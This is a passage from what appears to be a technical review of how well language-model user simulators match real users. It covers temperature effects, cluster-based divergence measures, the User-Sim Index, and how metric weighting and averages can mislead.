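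The persona-mixture paper has a formula that shows what the simulator must then supply. If $c$ is the conversation so far, including the goal, and $z$ stands for everything about the speaker that $c$ leaves out, the probability of a message $u$ is

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\,p(z \mid c)\,dz$$

The less detailed the goal is, the more the result depends on $p(z \mid c)$, the model's distribution over people who might have written the conversation so far. A base model has learned from a great many authors, while a post-trained model is likely to produce the same polite person each time.

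This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. The tutoring experiment supports it indirectly. When Qwen 3.5 9B was given a profile of the student's writing, behaviour and knowledge as well as the task, its similarity to the real student rose from 2.57 to 3.43, a much bigger gain than from steering. A direct test would give the same simulator short goals and detailed goals from the same conversations, and measure how much its simulated users differ from one another with each.

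### Variation that real users don't show

The easiest way to make a simulator more varied is to raise its sampling temperature $T$, the setting that controls randomness. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the probability $p_k$ of each option becomes

$$\tilde p_k \propto p_k^{1/T}$$

A temperature above 1 makes rare options more common, but a language model applies it to each token separately, and rare tokens can produce nonsense as well as unusual opinions. Raising the temperature therefore does not exactly reverse the sharpening that Zhang and colleagues describe.

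Suppose a simulator has a 90% chance at each word of picking the obvious continuation, a 9.9% chance of picking a reasonable alternative and a 0.1% chance of picking something absurd. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 changes these chances to 73%, 24% and 2.4%. The chance that a twenty-word message contains an absurd word rises from 2% to 39%. The simulated users now differ more from one another, but partly because they say absurd things that no real user would.

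Most measurements of this effect come from simulated surveys. In *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.2 brought the spread of answers to each question closer to the human spread but hardly changed which answers went together. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared correlations between questionnaires. For all three models tested, these correlations moved further from the human ones as the temperature rose above its default.

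Raising the temperature sometimes adds little variety. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), raising it from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the answers from a version of Tulu fine-tuned on survey answers. Higher settings can also degrade the text. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), most models were incoherent at a temperature of 2, and at 1.5 over 70% of the open models' answers were in an unusable format.

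*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports a better result from experiments on business decisions, where higher temperatures brought the distribution of choices closer to the human one. But the comparison excludes hallucinated answers, which were common at high temperatures. The test closest to user simulation is in *What Would GPT Click* (2026), where models chose where to click first on a screen and explained why. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 made the explanations slightly less varied but didn't significantly change how well the clicks matched people's. Temperature seems likely to have similar limits in conversations with an assistant, but these experiments don't establish that.

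Base models can be too varied even at ordinary settings. The persona-mixture paper reports perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. On WildChat, Mistral's base model had a perplexity of 3.6 on real users' messages and 9.0 on its own. A model's perplexity on human text can't be lower than the text's unpredictability, so the real messages must vary less per token than the simulated ones. All six base models show this gap on WildChat, though some of it may come from long pasted passages, which are easy to predict. In one example, the real user asks which version of the chatbot this is, and the base model writes "How can we make you the me?"

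Personas are a more controlled source of variety. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) suggests varying a person's general features widely and the details less, so that each simulated person stays coherent. But the personas have to vary in the ways that users do. In *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), random personas from the PersonaHub collection did little to vary simulators' behaviour. A detailed persona can also make a simulator talk about itself much more than real users do, as the earlier results for GPT-5.2 showed.

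Some developers also aim for the wrong amount of variety. *RecUserSim* (2025), a simulator for testing recommender systems, rates its users as more diverse when they are spread more evenly across categories of message length, information and formality. If 80% of real users write short messages, a simulator that writes equal numbers of short, medium and long messages would score higher on this measure than the real users, but nearly half of its messages would have to change length category to match theirs.

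## Can comparing whole distributions of behaviour capture both?

A simulator's users resemble real users as a population if each kind of behaviour is about as common in both groups. Comparing these frequencies should expose both a simulator that leaves out impatient customers and one whose customers behave in ways real ones don't. Mehri, Laban and colleagues developed such a comparison in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* and tried it on 24 simulators. It compares descriptions of what users do, which the vocabulary measures don't capture.

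### From conversations to clusters

The method starts with a set of real conversations. A language model summarises each one as a user goal, and the simulator pursues that goal with an assistant, so every real conversation has a simulated counterpart. Another model, Qwen3.5-122B, then describes the user's behaviour in each conversation on six facets. Four concern the whole conversation: how the user makes requests, responds to the assistant, gives background information, and writes (tone, length, politeness). The other two concern the function of each message. One is a short description based on the DAMSL annotation scheme, and the other consists of labels such as "inform", "request" or "thank", adapted from the SGD dataset.

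The describing model has to leave out the subject of the conversation, because otherwise two users with the same problem would look alike however differently they behaved. For example, it writes "the target artifact" instead of naming a Python script.

An embedding model turns each conversation's six descriptions, joined into one text, into a list of 1,024 numbers. The k-means algorithm then groups all the conversations, real and simulated, into 500 clusters by repeatedly assigning each conversation to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its members. If $P(c)$ is the share of real conversations in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, a perfect simulator has $Q(c) = P(c)$ in every cluster.

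### Precision, recall and divergence

A simulator can miss this target in two ways. It has low recall if it rarely shows behaviours that are common among real users, and low precision if it often shows behaviours that are rare among them. Mehri and colleagues measure both with the KL divergence, taken in each direction:

$$\text{forward: } \text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)} \qquad \text{backward: } \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

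Forward KL weights each cluster by its share of real users, so it is large when many real users behave in ways the simulator seldom produces. Backward KL weights by simulated users, so it is large when many of them behave in ways that real users seldom do. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, and rises with either failure:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

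With natural logarithms it runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no cluster in common.

Suppose there are only four clusters: terse, detailed, frustrated and gushing users.

| | Terse | Detailed | Frustrated | Gushing | Forward KL | Backward KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| Narrow simulator | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
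| Inventing simulator | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.14 |

The narrow simulator's forward KL comes mainly from the terse users, who are 25 times as common in reality as in the simulator and contribute 0.50 × ln 25, or 1.61. The inventing simulator's backward KL comes mainly from the gushing users, who are 40 times as common in the simulator as in reality and contribute 0.40 × ln 40, or 1.48.

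The narrow simulator's backward KL is also fairly high, although the simulator produces only kinds of users that really exist. The shares of each kind have to add up to 1, so a simulator that leaves out terse users must produce too many of some other kind. Backward KL therefore doesn't distinguish invented behaviour from real behaviour that the simulator overuses.

### The test of 24 simulators

Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. They tested 22 prompted models and two trained simulators, with Qwen3.5-122B as the assistant. As a baseline, they matched each real conversation with one from a different real user who had a similar goal. The table shows the JS divergence from real users for some of the simulators.

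| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b (trained) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best scores, 0.246 and 0.411, are about nine and twenty times the baseline. Chance can't explain gaps this large, because with 500 clusters and 5,000 conversations on each side, two random samples from one population should differ by about 0.025. The two groups of real users are therefore about as close as this test can measure.

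UserLM-8b scored best on writing, but its training data overlaps with the test conversations, which may have inflated its score. Excluding UserLM-8b, Gemini has the best writing score, 0.466. Larger models don't reliably do better. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters came closer to real users than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion on both tasks.

In a small additional experiment on writing, the base model of Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.557 and the post-trained version scored 0.609. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training makes simulators narrower, but the experiment covered only one pair of models and one task.

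The overall score can hide large differences between facets. These are the JS divergences on coding when each facet has its own clusters:

| | Other real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.163 | 0.229 |
| Responses | 0.032 | 0.279 | 0.302 | 0.408 |
| Context | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.222 | 0.242 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.550 | 0.417 | 0.356 |
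| DAMSL | 0.026 | 0.425 | 0.429 | 0.431 |
| SGD | 0.321 | 0.676 | 0.627 | 0.505 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are practically tied overall, but GPT-5.4 is much closer to real users in style, and UserLM-8b is closer still. For a developer testing how an assistant handles curt customers, UserLM-8b might be the best of the three, despite its worse overall score. The overall score combines all six descriptions in one embedding, without anyone choosing how much each facet should count.

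### Why forward and backward KL hardly differ

The difference between forward and backward KL should show whether a simulator mainly misses behaviours or mainly invents them, but in practice the two are almost equal. On coding, they differ by less than 0.03 for 22 of the 24 simulators. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scores 0.260 forward and 0.256 backward. UserLM-8b is the clearest exception, at 0.328 forward and 0.388 backward, which suggests that it invents or overuses behaviours more than it misses them.

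It would be a remarkable coincidence if nearly every simulator missed and invented behaviour in equal measure. A likelier explanation is smoothing. A cluster with real users but no simulated ones would make forward KL infinite, so Mehri and colleagues add $1/k$ to every cluster, where $k$ is the number of clusters. That would hardly matter if they added it to the number of conversations in each cluster, but it matters a great deal if they added it to the shares. *Mine, Sample, Render*, which uses the same divergences, gives the second version for one of its own experiments:

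$$\tilde P(c) = \frac{P(c) + 1/k}{2}$$

This replaces half of each distribution with a uniform one. Equally drastic smoothing must have been applied to the KL figures for the 24 simulators, because without smoothing the JS divergence can never exceed a quarter of the sum of forward and backward KL. For Qwen3.5-2B on writing, a quarter of that sum is 0.32, but the JS divergence is 0.66.

Applying the formula to the four-cluster example shows what is lost:

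| | Forward and backward KL | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow simulator | 1.69 and 0.99 | 0.28 and 0.26 |
| Inventing simulator | 0.46 and 1.18 | 0.10 and 0.13 |

The two simulators fail in very different ways, but after smoothing, each has nearly equal scores in both directions. Nearly equal scores are therefore weak evidence that a simulator's two failures are equally serious.

The SGD facet does show a large difference between the two directions. Mehri and colleagues take this as a sign that simulators miss some of the variety in real users' dialogue acts, but it seems to come from the way the facet is measured, because the baseline group of real users shows almost exactly the same ratio. On coding, GPT-5.4 has a forward KL of 0.948 and a backward KL of 0.615, while the baseline has 0.630 and 0.414.

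### Missed and invented behaviours

Reading the clusters is a more direct way to tell the two failures apart. Mehri and colleagues did this for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. They sorted the clusters into those with mostly real users, mostly simulated users, or a rough balance of both, then extracted the terms most typical of each group's descriptions.

The behaviours Gemini missed were mostly brusque, with terms such as "message terse", "authoritative" and "issues command". Those it invented were enthusiastic, with terms such as "thanks awesome", "consistent positivity" and "formal pleasantries". Gemini did reproduce much of the problem-solving, including rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out errors. A developer can act on these findings much more easily than on a divergence of 0.246, although some extracted terms, such as "does respond", mean very little.

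The clusters seem to group similar behaviour. Fifteen graduate students in computer science read 25 sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out. They were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But they read only the descriptions, so this doesn't show that the descriptions matched the conversations.

Users in the same cluster can also differ in ways that matter for realism. With equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, a JS divergence of 0.246 means that someone who knew only a conversation's cluster could tell whether it came from a real user or from Gemini at most 84% of the time. A simple classifier given the full embeddings was right 96% of the time. The embeddings evidently contain signs of simulation that are lost in clustering, and the descriptions had already left out the user's actual wording.

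A simulator could exactly match the share of conversations in every cluster and still write messages that no customer would type, so the realism of individual conversations needs a separate measure.

### Mixing simulators

If simulators have different weaknesses, a developer might get a better population of simulated users by combining several of them. Most of the 24 simulators are too alike for this to help much. The JS divergence was below 0.10 for 30% of the pairs of simulators. UserLM-8b differed most from the others, with an average divergence of 0.41.

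Mehri and colleagues mixed pairs of simulators by choosing at random which one would play each user. The first number in each table cell is the JS divergence of the better simulator alone, and the second is the JS divergence of the mixture.

| Pair | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 → 0.226 | 0.466 → 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.246 → 0.251 | 0.411 → 0.401 |
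| gpt-oss-120b and UserLM-8b | 0.343 → 0.309 | 0.411 → 0.438 |
| gemma-4-31B and UserLM-8b | 0.297 → 0.270 | 0.411 → 0.441 |
| gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 → 0.346 | 0.545 → 0.572 |

A mixture can't have a higher JS divergence than the average of its two members, so some improvement over the worse simulator is guaranteed. Some pairs also beat the better simulator, which is the real test, but the gains are small, and only the first pair in the table improves on both tasks. Adding UserLM-8b improves the results on writing for Gemini and GPT-5.4 but not for the other two models paired with it, although Mehri and colleagues say in general terms that adding a distinctive simulator such as UserLM-8b helps on that task.

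Mixing two simulators doesn't change the individual conversations, so the mixture's average realism score lies between those of its members. Mixing also can't supply behaviour that both simulators lack, and it only makes behaviour that one of them invents less common. In the four-cluster example, an equal mixture of the two simulators has a JS divergence of 0.140, barely below the 0.143 of the simulator that invents behaviour, and a fifth of the mixture's users still gush.

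### Sampling behaviours from real conversations

A simulator may also be able to write terse or demanding users well but not do so often enough. A developer could then measure how common each behaviour is among real users and request it at that rate. *Mine, Sample, Render* tested this idea on the same 5,000 WildChat coding conversations.

The researchers first set aside 600 other coding conversations from WildChat. GPT-5-mini compared 60 of them in groups of twelve and listed ways the users differed, such as whether they pasted in code or opened with a bare command. It then went through the remaining 540 one at a time, adding any new differences to the list. This produced a compact list of 84 behaviours, and a second, more permissive pass produced 465. GPT-5-mini then labelled all 600 conversations with the behaviours on each list.

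A program creates each simulated user by drawing behaviours one at a time, according to how often each occurs among real users who share the behaviours already drawn. It ignores some earlier draws if fewer than ten real conversations match them all. Common combinations therefore stay common, but new ones can also appear. The simulator receives the goal and the resulting profile, with short quotations from real users as examples.

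For comparison, one group of other simulated users received only the goal, and another received the goal and one of 5,855 coding-related personas from PersonaHub. Coverage here is the percentage of clusters containing real users that also contain at least one simulated user.

| Simulator | JS, goal only | JS, PersonaHub | JS, sampled behaviours | Coverage, goal only | Coverage, PersonaHub | Coverage, sampled behaviours |
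|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.532 | 46% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.517 | 0.537 | 0.309 | 63% | 59% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.366 | 30% | 26% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.607 | 0.617 | 0.328 | 40% | 36% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.609 | 0.606 | 0.298 | 39% | 42% | 78% |

The sampled behaviours in the table come from the compact list, and the longer list gave similar results. For every model except GPT-5-mini, sampling reduced the divergence by at least 40%. This is a much larger reduction than mixing achieved, and it suggests that these models could already produce much of the missing behaviour.

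PersonaHub personas made both measures worse for four of the five models and helped Kimi only slightly. A persona describes who the user is, but a database administrator and a physics student may well write to a chatbot the same way. PersonaHub also wasn't built to match how often each behaviour occurs among real users.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) found a similar problem on ColBench, a set of coding tasks. When a language model wrote ten personas for each task, a classifier's average probability that the simulated users were human rose from 0.31 to 0.54, but a coverage score, which measures how well the group matches the range of real users, fell from 0.57 to 0.35. On customer-service tasks, the same kind of personas raised both scores.

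Coverage is a generous measure, because a single simulated conversation covers a cluster, however many real users are in it. The narrow simulator in the four-cluster example would probably score 100%. Yet GPT-4o, given only the goals, missed 70% of the clusters in nearly 5,000 conversations, which is a very poor result. Even with sampled behaviours, every model missed more than a fifth of the clusters.

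The experiment doesn't show whether the sampled users also sound natural. The researchers rated the quality of 3D chairs designed with the same method, but not the realism of individual conversations. A profile that combines dozens of behaviours might well produce stilted messages.

*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* compared simulated users with real ones, both as a population and individually. A model wrote a description of each user's task and behaviour, and GPT-5.4 mini then played that user. The JS divergence was 0.389 when the description covered only the task and 0.315 when it also covered behaviour. Training the describing model to write more useful descriptions improved both the population match and the individual match. The divergence fell to 0.273, and a judge's rating of similarity to the original user rose from 3.4 to 5.0 out of 10.

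That test sorted only 700 conversations of each kind into 500 clusters. With so few conversations per cluster, even a perfect simulator would have a JS divergence of roughly 0.2 by chance. So 0.273 probably overstates the remaining gap, and scores from tests of different sizes aren't comparable.

### Dependence on the describing model and the reference population

The descriptions have a large effect on the results. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the users' messages directly, GPT-5.4's divergence on coding fell from 0.248 to 0.070. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped from first place to twentieth, and UserLM-8b from seventh to last. Mehri and colleagues argue that raw messages look similar because they share subjects and words, which is plausible given that the real and simulated users have the same goals. But using descriptions makes the ranking depend on what the describing model includes in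 them.

Repeating the analysis with other embedding models, clustering algorithms and numbers of clusters gave similar rankings, with correlations of at least 0.80. These tests didn't vary the model that writes the descriptions, though that choice seems more important. If the model tended to call any short message "terse", for example, the analysis could miss a difference between busy users and rude ones.

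*Mine, Sample, Render* used GPT-5.4 to write the descriptions, and also changed the embedding model, the assistant and the wording of the goals. In that study, GPT-5.5 with only a goal scored 0.517, about twice the 0.248 that the older GPT-5.4 scored in the original test. The newer model is probably not twice as far from real users. The study also has no baseline of other real users, so its figures are best used to compare simulators within the study.

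Counting features directly avoids the need for a describing model. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* represents each conversation as 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the user pushes back. It then measures the distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, which roughly corresponds to recall, and from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one, which roughly corresponds to precision. Neither measure needs clusters. Anyone can check how the features were counted, but behaviour outside the 19 features has no effect on the score.

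Every version of the comparison also depends on whose conversations are the reference. WildChat's users came to a free public chatbot on a website popular with developers, and the test used only English conversations about coding and writing. A bank whose customers are older or less technical could make its simulator worse by matching it to WildChat.

The real WildChat users talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated ones talked to Qwen, and this difference may explain some of the measured gap. We can't tell from the baseline how much it explains, because both groups of real users talked to ChatGPT. Comparing real users of two different assistants would help separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of simulating the users.

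Developers sometimes have good reason to use a simulator that doesn't closely match the reference. If only one customer in a thousand is abusive, a simulator with the right proportions would need thousands of conversations to test how an assistant handles abuse. A developer might sensibly make half of the simulated customers abusive for that test, but the simulator would then get a very poor divergence score.

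## Should the measures be merged into one score?

A developer who has measured several simulators for realism, diversity and behaviour still has to choose one. Separate scores, like those in MirrorBench, are enough if one simulator is better on all of them. They aren't enough to choose between simulators like Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o, each of which did better on one criterion. An index makes that choice possible by combining the scores into one number. Developers can also keep the tests separate and reject any simulator that fails one of them.

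### How the User-Sim Index works

The User-Sim Index comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, by Zhou and colleagues. In that study, 451 adults living in the United States played the customers in τ-bench. They had 495 conversations, three for each of 165 shop and airline tasks. They read the user goal, chatted with an assistant based on GPT-5.2 and then answered a survey about it. Thirty-one language models, four of them trained to simulate users, played the same customers with the same assistant.

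GPT-5 screened the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the part well enough. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers would have kept. If it rejected careless participants more often than conscientious ones, the reference group is more careful than real customers.

The index starts with 19 features of the user's messages, which a program counts mostly by matching words and patterns.

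| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Words per message, messages of three words or fewer, polite words, dashes, bare acknowledgements, variation in message length, repeated phrases, talking like the assistant |
| Information | Words in the first message, share of all words in the first two messages, identifiers such as order numbers, words per message (again) |
| Clarification | Uncertainty, certainty, pushback, clarification questions, other questions |
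| Error reaction | Emotion, accusations, changes of plan |

For each feature, the Sørensen–Dice coefficient compares the simulator's average $M$ with the human average $H$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

This coefficient normally measures the overlap between two sets. For two numbers, it depends only on their ratio, and is 100 if they are equal and 67 if one is twice the other. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people did in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives 7. The score for each group, $D_1$ to $D_4$, is the average over its features.

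The fifth part compares how often the assistant succeeds. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into bins by difficulty and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the success rate with the simulator and the success rate with people:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

Here $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of tasks. Suppose the assistant solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones with people, but 60% of each with a simulator. If there are equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the overall success rate is 60% with both people and the simulator, but the ECE is 0.30.

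For the last part, the model rates the assistant in the same survey that people answered. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between its ratings and theirs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is the plain average of all six parts:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + 100(1-\text{MAE})\big)$$

### What the study found

The table shows people and eight of the simulators. The scores for people come from comparing participants with one another.

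| | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Survey | ECE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.069 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.122 | 76.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.8 | 82.6 | 78.3 | 66.6 | 76.7 | 0.094 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.196 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.331 | 70.9 |
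| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.206 | 69.3 |
| UserLM-8b (trained) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.154 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.212 | 59.9 |
| HumanLM-opinion (trained) | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.215 | 46.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index of the 31 simulators, at 76.0, which is 17 points below people. Newer models don't reliably do better, as the two Gemini models show. Gemini 3.1 Pro and HumanLM-opinion were nearly tied for the lowest divergence from real users on WildChat coding conversations, but on this index they rank 24th and last, respectively. The two studies use different tasks and measures, so a good score in one doesn't reliably predict a good score in the other.

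A task in which a customer wants to return an air purifier illustrates what the style and information scores measure. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote two full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The person took eight messages to finish the task, compared with three for GPT-4o. UserLM-8b gave nearly twice as many identifiers per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

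The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models made the test easier than people did, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". With the four trained simulators, the assistant succeeded less often than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

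Models also tended to rate the assistant higher than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like it felt were higher than people's by 55% of the scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18%. Its ratings of task completion were slightly lower than people's. The benchmark's own database check also agreed poorly with people, who considered the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. Some of these participants may have been wrong, because a customer can't easily tell that the assistant has made a mistake in the shop's records.

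The paper's appendix has a second set of index scores in which, for nearly all the models, only the ECE differs. People score 92.7 instead of 92.9, GPT-5.1 rises from 70.9 to 73.5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash overtakes Llama 4 Maverick for second place. A different grouping of tasks by difficulty could explain this. Differences of two or three points between simulators therefore don't mean much.

Scores also depend on the assistant. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant for five of the simulators, the simulators' ranking stayed almost the same, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's style score rose from 51.6 to 71.6. The human reference still came from conversations with GPT-5.2, so scores from tests with different assistants aren't comparable.

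### A prompt that helped and hurt

Zhou and colleagues also tried to close the gap by prompting. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors. The table gives the published percentages and the Dice coefficients calculated from them.

| | People | Usual prompt | Persona prompt | Dice, usual | Dice, persona |
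|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite words | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 | 40 | 56 |
| Words in first two messages | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 85 | 91 |
| Clarification questions | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 89 |
| Uncertainty | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 | 92 | 63 |
| Dashes | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Emotion | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 100 | 70 |
| Changes of plan | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 80 | 67 |

The simulator became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Almost all of the fall came from the error reaction score, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1, and the ECE, which rose from 0.18 to 0.29. A developer who saw only the index would probably discard the new prompt, although it contains instructions worth keeping.

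The error reaction score is also sensitive to small changes. If each conversation has about eight user messages, 1.3% of the messages in 50 conversations is about five, so two or three fewer emotional messages lower the score on that feature by 30 points. Zhou and colleagues warn that this part of the index counts emotional words even when the assistant hasn't just made an error. They also say that the experiment is too small to show that prompting can't work.

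Dice coefficients behave oddly for any feature that is rare among people. GPT-5-mini used dashes in 59% of its messages. If a developer deleted them all, the score for dashes would fall from 6 to 0, because the formula gives 0 when only one of the two numbers it compares is 0. If the developer instead left dashes in one of every 35 messages that had them, the score would be 100 and the whole index would rise by two points, but the simulated customers would seem no more real.

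### Matching the averages

Like MirrorBench's average z-score, the Dice coefficient compares averages, so a simulator can get full marks without any variation between users. Suppose half of the real customers write 58% of their messages in three words or fewer and the other half never do, so the average is 29%. A simulator in which every customer writes 29% of their messages that short scores 100 on this feature, though it reproduces neither group. Zhou and colleagues describe simulators as too uniform, but their index includes variation in message length only within a conversation, so it can't detect that a simulator's users are all alike.

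In October 2026, Eric Zelikman, who runs the AI company humans&, showed that a simple program could match these averages closely enough to score about 95% on the four behavioural parts, where people average 91.7%. People score below 100% because the averages always differ slightly between groups of participants. A program built to match the averages directly doesn't have this problem. In principle, it could send stock phrases and add "please" to 15% of them, regardless of what the assistant writes.

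The other two parts of the index might not expose such a program. If the assistant never succeeded with it, the ECE would equal the success rate with people, 0.636, and that part would still contribute 36.4 points. The four scores of 95 would contribute another 380, so the program would need only 40 points on the survey to match DeepSeek's index of 76.0. Every language model in the study got more than 60 on the survey, and the program could probably get 40 by choosing the middle answer to every question.

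Zhou and colleagues present the word counts as transparent indicators, not as a complete model of behaviour. They also recommend that benchmarks report behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately, because a simulator may resemble people on one and not on another. On this view, the index is a summary to be read alongside its parts. That answers the objection that an average hides weaknesses well, but it doesn't answer Zelikman's demonstration, because his program does well on the behavioural parts too. Exposing the program requires a different kind of measure, such as a judge or classifier that reads whole conversations.

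Researchers already use versions of the index to compare new simulators. *MIMESIS* leaves out the survey, for which it had no human answers, and averages the other five parts. Its own nine-billion-parameter simulator scores 80.17 and GPT-5.5 scores 76.69, while people score 91.75. OSim-8B, a model from *OdysSim* (2026) trained on 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets, has the highest simulator score in the comparison, 80.44. It nearly matches people on error reaction, with 93.2 against their 93.5. These two models may well be better simulators than GPT-5.5, but a program with 95 on each behavioural part and no successful conversations would score 83.3 on the same five-part index, higher than either of them.

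### Every index has weights

Even when an index weights its groups equally, the weight of each feature depends on how the features are grouped. In the User-Sim Index, the style group has eight features and the error reaction group has three, so each style feature makes up 1/48 of the index and each error reaction feature 1/18. Phrases such as "on second thought", an error reaction feature, therefore count nearly three times as much as the share of short messages, a style feature, and it's hard to see why they should.

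A measure's influence on the merged score also depends on how widely its scores are spread. Among the 27 general-purpose models, survey scores range from 68.8 to 78.3 and error reaction scores from 43.3 to 88.1. Both measures have a weight of one sixth, but error reaction affects the ranking much more because the models differ more on it. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found a similar imbalance in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which tests how assistants affect people. Ten models differed by up to 38.6 points in avoiding harmful behaviour but only 15.9 points in showing helpful behaviour. Their rankings changed with the choice of weights, and readers can trace the published total scores back to individual metrics and transcripts.

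The weights in a merged score can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, simulators A and B have scores out of 100 for realism and for how closely their diversity matches that of real users.

| | Realism | Diversity match | Equal weights | Diversity counts double | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 90 | 40 | 65.0 | 56.7 | 40 |
| Simulator B | 65 | 60 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 60 |

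A scores higher when realism and diversity have equal weight, but B scores higher if diversity counts double. The order changes when realism has a weight of 4/9, or about 44%. A developer can't determine from the measurements whether the right weight is 40% or 50%.

The same thing happens with real simulators. On the four behavioural parts alone, GPT-5.1 averages 71.5 and Llama 4 Maverick 69.1. With all six parts, Llama leads 73.9 to 70.9, because the assistant's success rates with GPT-5.1 are much further from its success rates with people. A developer who wants natural test conversations and one who wants accurate success rates should probably choose different models.

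### Three tests of a simulated shopper

Google's *ConvApparel* keeps three tests separate. For its dataset, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes and shoes in 4,146 conversations with an assistant that recommends products. The researchers sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant without telling the participants. This assistant misread keywords, focused on the least important requirement and offered irrelevant fun facts, and its product search used only part of the information about each item. The participants later rated each turn. On a scale from 0 to 1, frustration averaged 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, while satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

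The researchers built three simulators from Gemini models. One had only a prompt, another also received three similar real conversations as examples at every turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the dataset. Each simulator had 300 conversations with each assistant.

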